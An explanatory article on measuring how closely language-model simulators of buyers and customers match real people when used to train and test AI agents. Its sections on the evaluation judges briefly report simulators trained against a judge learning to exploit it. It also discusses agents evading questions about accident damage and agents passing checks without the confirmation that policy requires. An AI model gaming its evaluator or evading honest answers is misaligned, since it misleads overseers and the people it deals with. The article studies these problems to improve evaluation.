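# How faithfully language models play the people an AI agent deals with

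## What are simulated counterparties, and what does fidelity mean?

A simulated counterparty is a language model that plays a person an AI agent deals with, such as a buyer, a rival in a negotiation or someone the agent is trying to persuade. Developers use simulated counterparties to train agents and to test them before release. The practice is a form of user simulation, which *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) defines as having an intelligent agent mimic real users as they work with a system to accomplish some task. Researchers in information retrieval began simulating users in the 1970s, and builders of dialogue systems followed some decades later, often with hand-written rules. Language models made simulated people fluent, but a simulator can sound like a person and may still not behave like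 one. Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches that of the people it stands for.

### A used-car sale

Suppose the owner of a ten-year-old hatchback asks an AI system to sell the car. The AI system is the agent, which writes messages and may also use tools, for instance to look up the service record. The owner is its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the AI should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from third parties in the conversation, whose interests still count. The person who answers the advertisement is a third party, but "counterparty" is the better word because the agent has to strike a deal with that person.

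Before the agent deals with real buyers, its developer can have another language model, the simulator, play the buyer. The developer writes a prompt with a goal (a small car for under £6,000) and a persona, which is a description of the buyer, such as a nurse with a new job across town who knows little about engines and writes short messages. At each turn, the simulator receives this prompt and the conversation so far, then writes the buyer's next message. The conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop signal or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Most research on fidelity compares transcripts of conversations with simulated people to transcripts of conversations with real people.

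The usual simulator is a role-playing simulator, a general-purpose chat model instructed to act as a person. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical way such models are trained. A model first learns to predict text, then trains on examples of instructions and good responses, and then, optionally, trains further on human preferences between responses. The stages after text prediction are called post-training. They produce a helpful assistant, but a simulator may have to play someone quite different, such as a wary car buyer.

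A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained on what real people wrote so that it produces the human side of a conversation. WildChat is a common source of such text. Zhao and colleagues gave the public free use of chatbots built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to collect and share the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond a single exchange, and in a sample of the English ones, most opening messages ask for help with writing. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is larger but less tidy. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses towards its end. In both releases people are asking a chatbot for help rather than negotiating with it, so a simulator can learn little from WildChat about how people bargain, even if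 it learns how they type.

### Why developers simulate people, and for which jobs

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) describes live conversations with people as expensive, time-consuming and difficult to scale. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, cost about $0.23 per task. When *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) put people in that role, it allowed them 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A simulated person can also be reused, with the same persona and goal, to test a different agent. *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents* (Bernard, 2024) gives another reason to simulate, which is that developers can check an agent's quality before release and spare users bad or even harmful experiences.

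The case for simulated counterparties is strongest in reinforcement learning, a form of training where the agent tries things, receives a numerical score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This takes a great many conversations, and many of the early ones go badly. A half-trained seller might promise a warranty that doesn't exist, and a real buyer could rely on that promise.

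Reinforcement learning also makes fidelity matter more. Bernard and Balog define the aim of training as finding the agent strategy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In their formulation, each reward depends on the state of the conversation, the agent's move, the person's move and the next state. The best strategy therefore depends partly on the person's habits, and it may change if a simulator with different habits takes the person's place.

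A simulator can write the person's turns, and it can also rate the agent afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate jobs. In the car sale, the simulator would first write the buyer's messages and then answer a survey as the buyer about whether the seller was efficient, whether it felt human and whether the buyer would deal with it again. Skill at one job does not guarantee skill at the other. Among the sixteen simulators in the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people in its ratings of the agent but was furthest from them in its communication style.

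Developers may still want one model to both play the counterparty and grade the agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that small assistants trained on rewards taken directly from the simulator met more of the requirements on a test checklist than assistants trained on rewards from a separate judge model, and that this took much less computation. But if a simulated buyer is too trusting, the same flaw can distort the grades it gives.

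### Customers who are also counterparties

Much of the evidence on fidelity comes from τ-bench, a customer-service test by Yao and colleagues with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer by following a written instruction. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has tools that read and change a database of orders or reservations, and a policy document with the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could still pass this check after issuing a return without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. In one set of tasks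 in a successor, τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), much as both people take actions during a technical-support call.

A customer of this kind is the agent's user, but τ-bench's airline policy suggests that the customer can also be a counterparty. The policy requires the agent to deny requests that break the rules. For a cancelled flight, it allows a certificate worth $100 per passenger to certain customers, but the agent must not offer one unless the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation. The agent is working for both the airline and the traveller, and their interests conflict over the certificate, so the traveller is also a counterparty during that exchange. How often an agent faces this conflict with real travellers depends on how readily they complain, and a simulator that rarely complains will rarely produce it.

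Findings about simulated customers carry over to simulated counterparties best for behavior the two roles share: how people phrase things, how much they reveal at a time, and how long they stay patient. They carry over poorly to behavior that depends on opposed interests. The instructions in τ-bench allow only one correct outcome per task, so there is nothing to bargain over. In the car sale, the price can fall anywhere between the least the owner will take and the most the nurse will pay. Both sides keep their limit private, and both can gain by misstating it. The nurse may also bluff by inventing a cheaper car seen yesterday. Returning a water bottle seldom calls for bluffing, so a simulator's good record with returns is weak evidence of how well it simulates a bluff.

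Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points to another difference. A simulated τ-bench customer is given a goal and cannot decide to drop it, whereas real buyers lose interest and disappear. Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and 793 of them ended in a verified payment. These customers were spending their own money and were free to leave, so they are much closer to the nurse than a role-player with an assigned errand is. However, the recorded outcome is whether they paid, which doesn't measure how well anyone would have haggled.

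### Four kinds of fidelity

Researchers divide fidelity in different ways. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated online shoppers, uses five levels, from whether the simulator's output is a valid action to the results of whole shopping sessions. For counterparties, it helps to distinguish four things: the wording of single turns, the spread of behaviour across a population, the response to what the agent does, and the outcome of the interaction.

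Wording is the easiest aspect of fidelity to see. On one τ-bench task in Zhou and colleagues' study, the human customer identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." A simulated car buyer can get the wording right by writing "still for sale? any rust" with a believable typo. But good wording is a poor guide to the other aspects of fidelity. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalised dialogue, tried retrieval, which looks up related material and adds it to the simulator's prompt. This brought the wording closer to real users' for 11 of 12 models. Of the ten models with complete results on how users signal approval or displeasure, only three improved on each measure. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also warns against treating any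 one measure of wording as a proxy for a simulator's usefulness in training.

A simulation has a faithful spread of behaviour when its simulated people vary as real people do. Each of two hundred simulated used-car buyers may be convincing alone, yet all of them may open politely, ask about mileage and offer slightly below the asking price. Some real buyers offer half the price, and some never reply. Judging messages one by one will not reveal this problem, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured fidelity on single responses or features. The paper's method groups behaviours into clusters and compares how real and simulated users are distributed across them.

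Conversely, a simulated population can match real people overall while individuals in it behave wrongly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, found that population measures can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal or ignores a constraint. For example, simulated buyers may haggle as often as real ones, even though one playing a nurse with £6,000 to spend agrees to pay £8,000.

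Response to the agent is harder to test, because one needs to know what people would have done if the agent had behaved differently. Meshi and colleagues built two shopping assistants, one helpful and one deliberately confusing and tangential, and randomly assigned paid participants to one or the other. Across 4,146 conversations, average reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. A faithful simulator has to reproduce this shift. In their test, which they call counterfactual validation, a simulator given only conversations with the good assistant should still express more frustration and criticism when paired with the bad one.

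If the agent in the car sale dodged a question about accident damage, many real buyers would grow suspicious, and some would leave. A simulator tuned on transcripts of honest sellers could match the wording and spread of those transcripts, yet carry on amiably after the evasion. Of the four kinds, this one probably matters most for honesty, because an agent in training learns from the buyer's reaction that evasion has bad consequences. Chen's study shows that the failure can be selective. When the simulator was given the first part of a real conversation, it continued much as the customer had if that customer went on to buy, but it made customers who never bought sound far more interested than they were.

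Developers usually care most about outcomes, such as whether the car sells, for how much, and how often the agent succeeds. Averaging these outcomes can hide errors in the simulation. In a study with participants in the United States, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest retail tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. These errors partly cancel in an overall success rate. Similarly, simulated buyers who buy too many cheap cars and too few expensive ones could produce the correct number of sales but mislead the developer about how well each kind sells.

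Bernard and Balog compared simulators on how closely they behave like people and how well they predict outcomes. In several cases, the more human-like of two simulators was the worse predictor. The researchers conclude that simulators used for training should behave like real people, while those used for evaluation should predict accurately. Bernard's earlier research plan had instead called for close mimicry in evaluation.

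Predictions can be accurate to different degrees. In their example, two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them scores of 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, so a developer choosing between two car-selling agents could use either. But a forecast of 0.8 would badly mislead anyone who wants to know how many cars the better agent will sell.

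## How is a simulator compared with real people?

A simulated car buyer rarely has only one correct thing to say next, so researchers can't simply mark a simulator's messages right or wrong. Instead, they compare its conversations with those of real people, usually on the same tasks. They might count features of the wording, compare how often the agent succeeds, compare the mix of behaviours, train a classifier to tell simulated conversations from real ones, or check whether simulated and real people rate agents similarly.

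### Counting features

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and had 31 simulators play the same customers. They then picked features of the customers' messages, counted them on both sides, and turned each pair of numbers into a score called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one, then

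Dice = 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

For example, polite turns, meaning those with a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry", made up 49.0% of turns when GPT-4o played the customer and 15.3% when people did. The score is twice the smaller figure divided by the sum of both, times 100, which here is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Equal figures score 100, and a simulator that never does something people sometimes do scores 0.

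The score depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. A simulator that hedges twice as often as people scores 67 whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%, so a small error in a rare habit lowers the score as much as a large error in a common one. The score also doesn't distinguish between doing too much of something and doing too little. And because M and H are averages, a simulator whose customers are all mildly polite can match a population in which some people are effusive and others curt.

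The counts are rough. Zhou and colleagues used word lists and search patterns, which take little effort to run and are easy for others to check, but don't account for how a word is used in a sentence. "Useless" counts as accusatory language, so a customer who calls an air purifier useless would be counted as hostile to the agent. The features meant to capture reactions to errors are the least reliable, since the counts cover all of a customer's turns and not just those that follow a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that checking the measure properly would require annotating the turns after real errors.

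Feature counts also leave out users who have left the conversation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), which uses WildChat conversations, notes that real users leave more often after a challenge, while simulators rarely do. If the most irritated car buyers leave after an evasive answer, the remaining replies come from the patient ones, and an unrealistically patient simulator will look like a good match.

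### Comparing how often the agent succeeds

A researcher can ignore the wording and look only at results. Outcome calibration error, which papers call ECE, is the usual measure. Seshadri and colleagues adapted it from a check on classifiers, which asks whether a classifier that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. In their version, one sorts tasks into groups by difficulty, finds the agent's success rate in each group with simulated people and with real ones, takes the size of the difference, and averages over the groups:

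ECE = Σ w(g) · |p_sim(g) − p_human(g)|

Here p_sim(g) and p_human(g) are the two success rates in group g, and w(g) is that group's share of the tasks or conversations.

Suppose the car-selling agent has 100 cars, 60 easy to sell and 40 hard. With simulated buyers it sells 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. With real buyers it sells 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24, which is large. But the agent sells 62 cars either way, so anyone who compared only the totals would find no error.

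Grouping tasks by difficulty stops errors on easy tasks from cancelling out errors on hard ones, but errors can still cancel within a group, and the result depends heavily on how difficulty is defined. Seshadri and colleagues grouped their τ-bench tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then compared those same rates with the human results, so luck affected both the grouping and the comparison. A task on which the agent really succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time and be placed in the 0% group. The agent would succeed on some of these tasks with real people even if the simulator were flawless, so part of the gap on the hardest tasks (0% simulated, 30.8% human) is probably an artefact. Luck is a less likely explanation for the opposite gap, on tasks with 60% simulated and 39.0% human success. The agent averaged about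 68% over all the retail tasks, so the group's true success rate would tend to be above 60%, closer to that average. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues instead defined difficulty by the average over all their simulators, which makes luck with any one simulator matter much less.

Even a very low error doesn't show how the agent got its results. For example, real buyers might refuse a car because the seller dodged a question about rust, while simulated buyers might refuse it because of its colour.

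### Six measures in one index

Zhou and colleagues combine both approaches in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts are averages of Dice scores. They cover communication style, how the customer gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth part is (1 − ECE) × 100. The sixth covers the simulator's other job, rating the agent. People and simulators answer the same survey after each conversation, and their answers are put on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulator's score is (1 − MAE) × 100, where MAE (mean absolute error) is the average size of the difference between its answers and people's. The index is the simple average of the six parts.

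| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.9 | 68.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 | 88.6 | 76.1 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

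GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 have nearly the same index, but their outcome errors are 0.339 and 0.114, so Claude Sonnet 4 is the better choice for a developer who wants to forecast success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest index of the three simulators and a very poor style score (26.4), but its outcome error (0.081) is as low as the error between separate groups of people.

A less obvious problem with the average is that style affects the ranking far more than outcomes do, even though the formula weights them equally. All but one of the 31 simulators score between 78 and 92 on outcomes, while style scores range from 22 to 61. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and report its parts separately, which is sensible.

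### Comparing the mix of behaviours

None of these measures captures variety directly. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, by Mehri, Laban and colleagues, compares how often different kinds of behaviour occur among real and simulated users. The real conversations come from WildChat, with 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model extracts the user's goal from each conversation, and the simulator then holds its own conversation with the same goal.

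A language model next describes how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated. The description covers six facets: how the user makes requests, how they respond to the assistant, how they supply background, their communication style, and two standard ways of labelling what each utterance does (informing, requesting, agreeing and so on). An embedding model converts each description into a long list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorts the descriptions of real and simulated users together into 500 groups, each representing one type of behaviour. The last step is to compare the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated ones.

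For that comparison Mehri and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P for the real shares and Q for the simulated ones. The forward divergence is Σ P · ln(P/Q), summed over the groups, and the backward divergence is Σ Q · ln(Q/P). Suppose that car buyers come in just three types:

| Type of buyer | Real share | Simulated share | Adds to forward KL | Adds to backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
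| Asks polite questions | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.235 | 0.376 |
| Haggles hard | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.208 | −0.104 |
| Loses interest and leaves | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Forward KL weights each type by how common it is among real people, so it grows when the simulator underrepresents something people do. Here the buyers who leave contribute the most to it. Backward KL weights each type by how common it is in the simulation, so it grows when the simulator produces a behavior too often or produces one that real people don't show. Here that comes from the surplus of polite questioners. Forward KL would be infinite if no simulated buyers left, so Mehri and colleagues add a small amount to every group before calculating it.

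The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not require choosing a direction. It is half the KL divergence from P to M plus half the KL divergence from Q to M, where M is the average of the two sets of shares, here (0.65, 0.225, 0.125). For the car buyers it is about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 0.69 (no overlap), the natural logarithm of 2.

The comparison is useful only if the clusters correspond to real kinds of behaviour. To check this, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The participants were right 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The ranking of simulators also changed little with a different embedding model, clustering algorithm or number of clusters.

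Mehri and colleagues also tried skipping the descriptions and embedding the raw conversations, and then the users' messages alone. Every simulator looked much closer to people, because each simulated user has the same goal as a real one. If both want help with the same Python script, their messages share a subject and vocabulary however differently the two behave, and an embedding of raw text picks up that resemblance. The descriptions are meant to remove the subject, but they make the comparison depend on what one language model records about a conversation. The odd-one-out test confirms that people can see the same groupings in the descriptions, but the annotators never compared the descriptions with the conversations, so the test can't detect a habit that the model leaves out.

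Like other population measures, this one can miss individuals who behave out of character. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore measures separately how well a simulator mimics a particular person and how well it covers a population. Measuring mimicry requires a conversation from that person for comparison.

### Discriminators and a bad shop assistant

Mehri and colleagues found that even a simple linear classifier could use their embeddings to tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. Some researchers use this kind of classifier as their main measure. They train a model, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person wrote the user's side of a conversation.

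For ConvApparel, the collection of shopping conversations with a good and a bad assistant, Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, one also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the real conversations. Their discriminator, a small Gemini model, classified conversations as human or simulated. It got only 57% right before training. After training on four-fifths of the human conversations and four-fifths of the 3,549 simulated ones, it got 99% of the rest right. Their human-likeness score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a conversation is human, and the average simulated conversation scored 0.004.

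That striking result is less informative than it looks. A crude classifier that considered only single words and pairs of words already reached 92%. A simulator can therefore be recognised almost at once by its word choices, which may make no difference to a shop assistant or a car seller. Also, when nearly every score is close to zero, the scores can't show which simulator is better.

The score also depends on how the discriminator was trained. When Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator on the prompted simulator alone, it gave the fine-tuned simulator an average score of 0.963, nearly fully human. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator gave that simulator 0.000. *CUEing User Simulators* likewise cautions that its own discriminator's score measures resemblance relative to the quirks of a basic simulator and is not a calibrated measure of human-likeness.

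In counterfactual validation, the more original part of ConvApparel, the simulators talk to the bad assistant. The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient. Like real people, the other two became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, even though they had been fitted only on conversations with the good assistant.

Meshi and colleagues measured each simulator's distance from real people with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the amount users wrote, the distance was 0.755 for the prompted simulator, 0.557 for the one with examples and 0.154 for the fine-tuned one. For accepting recommendations, the distances were 0.201, 0.102 and 0.015, in the same order. The fine-tuned simulator came closest to people on eight of eleven measures, according to the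 paper's table, although the text of the appendix names the simulator with examples instead. In the reverse experiment, a simulator with examples from the bad assistant talked to the good one, and it was closer to people than the prompted simulator on nine of eleven measures.

These results are encouraging, but some of the differences may just be variation between training runs. Oddly, the simulator fine-tuned only on good conversations was closer to the bad assistant's real users than one fine-tuned on both kinds, again on eight of eleven measures, and relevant extra data should not make a simulator worse. The experiment also covers only a bad assistant that was incompetent, not one that was deceitful. A shopper's annoyance at irrelevant shoes is quite different from a car buyer's suspicion of a seller who won't discuss the accident history. A comparable test for a counterparty would need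 real buyers who had met both a frank seller and an evasive one.

One can also measure reactions without building a bad agent, by using the mistakes that agents make anyway. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the User-Sim Index) look at whether the user's next message is positive or negative. They calculate

Δ = P(negative reply after an error) − P(negative reply otherwise)

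for real and for simulated users, and score the simulator at 100 × (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2). Suppose people reply negatively 60% of the time after an error and 20% of the time otherwise, so that Δ is 0.4. A simulator with rates of 30% and 20% has a Δ of 0.1 and scores 85. A simulator that doesn't react to errors at all still scores 80, so a high number here is weak reassurance.

### Do simulated and real people rate agents alike?

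A developer who only wants to know which of several agents people prefer may not care whether the simulator types like a person. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine AI assistants for either math tutoring or help writing a document. Afterwards, the workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each user in a new conversation and, in a separate step, rated the assistant's performance.

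Dou and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rank orders and runs from −1 (one is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). A simulator that was given the user's task and reasoned before each message reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The best profile for tutoring described only how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification. For writing, a full profile with the person's knowledge, preferences and style worked best. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

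These correlations come from 27 averages (nine assistants at three levels of difficulty or for three kinds of document), not from single conversations. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so a ρ of 0.77 doesn't mean the simulator can predict how a given person will rate a given chat. Because ρ depends only on the order of the scores, it would be the same if the simulator rated every assistant three points too high.

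Some of the disagreement comes from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the tutoring conversations that real people had held, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Even a perfect simulator might not do much better with the same rater, so the simulator's 0.77 looks rather good. However, the profiles could inflate that figure, because GPT-4o wrote each one from the same conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to match. If a weak assistant had annoyed someone, the profile might present some of that annoyance as a trait of the user, and the simulated user would then be annoyed with that assistant whatever it did.

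### Breaking simulators on purpose

The second Zhou group included that fault in a test of the measures themselves. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps, games and documents, and had a simulator replay each user with a new agent. They then repeated the replays with a deliberate fault: the simulated user pursued a different goal, dropped requirements, stopped early, approved broken work, or favoured one agent over the others. The faulty replays should score lower on a sound measure.

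There were ten faults, and a set of measures counted as catching a fault if at least one of its scores fell reliably. Three earlier sets, adapted from SimulatorArena and two similar benchmarks called VISTA and SWE-Together, caught six, five and six faults respectively. None detected a user who favoured one agent, a fault that would spoil any comparison between agents. Worse, their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal users. With VISTA's best single measure, a normal population outscored one made up entirely of users who approved broken work only about 1% of the time. This should worry anyone who builds counterparties, because a car buyer who is satisfied with a non-answer about the brakes has much the same fault.

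Stopping the simulator's conversations early raised its population scores, even though the simulated users then left before the work was finished. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users did, so shortening its conversations brought their length and mix of behaviours closer to the human figures.

Zhou and colleagues' own set of measures caught all ten faults. This result is less decisive because the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, and the set counts as catching a fault if even one of its scores drops. The measures are also weak on individual conversations. When the team set the best one strictly enough to let through only 5% of the faulty replays, it let through only 10% of the sound ones.

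### How alike are real people?

People differ from one another, so a simulator's score should be compared with the score one group of people gets against another, rather than with a perfect 100. Zhou and colleagues collected their τ-bench conversations in three separate batches to make this comparison, and the batches scored 92.7 against one another on the User-Sim Index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Mehri and colleagues paired each real user with another who had a similar goal and found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding, while their closest simulator was at 0.246. When Meshi and colleagues drew two random groups of 300 human shopping conversations, the groups were close to identical on nearly every measure. Groups of people therefore resemble one another much more closely than simulators resemble people.

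Individual people are harder to predict. In SimulatorArena, pairs of workers sometimes used the same assistant for the same problem or document topic. In tutoring, 56% of these pairs rated the interaction more than one point apart, and in 35% only one worker reached the right answer. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, asked 12 people to do what simulators usually do, which is to read a WildChat user's first message and the chatbot's reply, then write what the user said next. The people came no closer than language models to the real message in vocabulary, meaning and style. They did better on sentence structure and on predicting when the user would stop replying, a prediction on which all nine models did worse than a coin toss. Those models are old now, but their age doesn't affect the result for people. Much of what a person says next is unpredictable, so a simulator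 that fails to guess it may still be just as realistic.

A simulator's fidelity score also depends on which population it is compared with. Seshadri and colleagues found an outcome calibration error of 11.7 percentage points when they compared simulated customers with American speakers of Standard American English, and 20.3 points when they compared them with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

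Many of the "real people" in these studies are also playing a role. Zhou and colleagues gave participants written instructions to play a customer, such as someone who needs a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The shoppers in ConvApparel were paid contractors, and Meshi and colleagues told them to behave as if they were shopping for themselves. People in this position have little reason to get angry or give up, so they may behave more like a simulator than real customers do. If so, the published gaps between simulators and people are too small. The problem is probably worse for bargaining, because crowd workers lose nothing if they agree to overpay for an imaginary car.

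Quality control can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each participant had played the role well and answered the survey responsibly, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a sample that one of the researchers also labelled by hand, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations the researcher judged acceptable. If the rejected conversations tended to be terse or erratic, the remaining human data make the participants look slightly more consistent and forthcoming than they were.

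Language models are also often used to judge whether a simulator seems human, and the results vary with the judge and the question. In SimulatorArena's version of the Turing test, GPT-4o sees a real and a simulated conversation and picks the one it thinks is real. The ideal result is 50%, the same as guessing. A judge that is right only 30% of the time has also found a difference, because it keeps mistaking the simulator for the person. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tried ten sets of examples for a small judge model, which picked the real conversation 71% of the time with the best set. Human judges can do worse. In a blind test in *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators did no better than chance (51.6%) at telling simulated users from real ones, after the experimenters had evened out the formatting and the number of turns.

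Some judges score particular traits. The one in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) scores brevity, informality and how gradually the user gives out information. It gave real WildChat messages an average of 4.07 out of 5 and a language model's versions of the same messages an average of 2.94. But a simulator could get full marks on these traits even if its goals were unlike a real user's. *MirrorBench* (2026) found that a judge's rating of how human a simulator seems can differ substantially from how well the simulator's vocabulary matches people's.

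A judge can assess what a user did more reliably than how the user felt. ConvApparel's shoppers reported their own satisfaction and frustration at each turn, so Meshi and colleagues could compare outside ratings with those reports. On satisfaction, the language-model judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' (on Kendall's τ, another rank correlation), and human annotators did no better, at about 0.16. The judge and the annotators agreed with each other far more, at 0.58. Model judges are usually validated by showing that they agree with human annotators, and that test would have made this judge look fairly reliable even though neither it nor the annotators matched the shoppers' own reports well.

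Judges are even riskier when a developer trains a simulator to raise their scores. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that simulators trained this way learn to exploit the judge, scoring higher while assigning lower probability to what real people said.

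## Are simulated customers more cooperative and wordier than real ones?

Simulated customers are usually more cooperative and wordier than real ones. The evidence is stronger for cooperativeness, but some of the newest models object more often than people do.

The fullest comparison is the τ-bench study behind the User-Sim Index. Zhou and colleagues had 451 US residents and 31 simulators play the same customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The simulators were 18 proprietary models, nine open models, and four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or write like people. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation, so only the customer changed.

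### How the customers behaved

| Behaviour | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per turn, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
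| Turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

When playing the customer, GPT-4o almost never sent a very short message, while people did so in more than a quarter of their turns.

People also gave out information more slowly. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer took eight turns. An authentication error took up one of them, and when the agent asked which order it was, the customer wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the customer, finished in three turns because it volunteered that it had forgotten the order number and wanted the refund through PayPal. An agent with a customer like that hardly has to work out what to ask. Volunteering information would matter more in the car sale, where a simulated nurse who starts by stating a £6,000 limit gives the seller the most useful fact in the negotiation.

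Zhou and colleagues measure this front-loading as the share of a customer's words that fall in the first two turns. On a subset of 50 tasks, the share was 43% for GPT-5-mini and 32% for people. Part of that difference may come from conversation length, since a customer who finishes in three turns is bound to say most of their words in the first two.

Hedging varied more between simulators. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, sometimes theatrically. One customer wanted to swap a luggage set for the same set in red. The human participant asked "Is that even possible?" and continued with the request, whereas GPT-4o wondered if it was cursed with bad luck and said it was crossing its fingers. UserLM-8B hedged less than people and expressed certainty ten times as often as they did. It also sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer.

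When something went wrong, people were more inclined to complain ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators were more inclined to suggest something else. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human customer answered "No" to the proposed changes and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

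Not every simulator has all of these habits. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini was polite in 44% of turns, against 11% for people, but it hedged about as often as they did (7% against 6%) and changed approach less often (8% against 12%). GPT-5-mini and people both expressed emotion in 1.3% of turns, a rate so low that a simulator can't fall far short of it.

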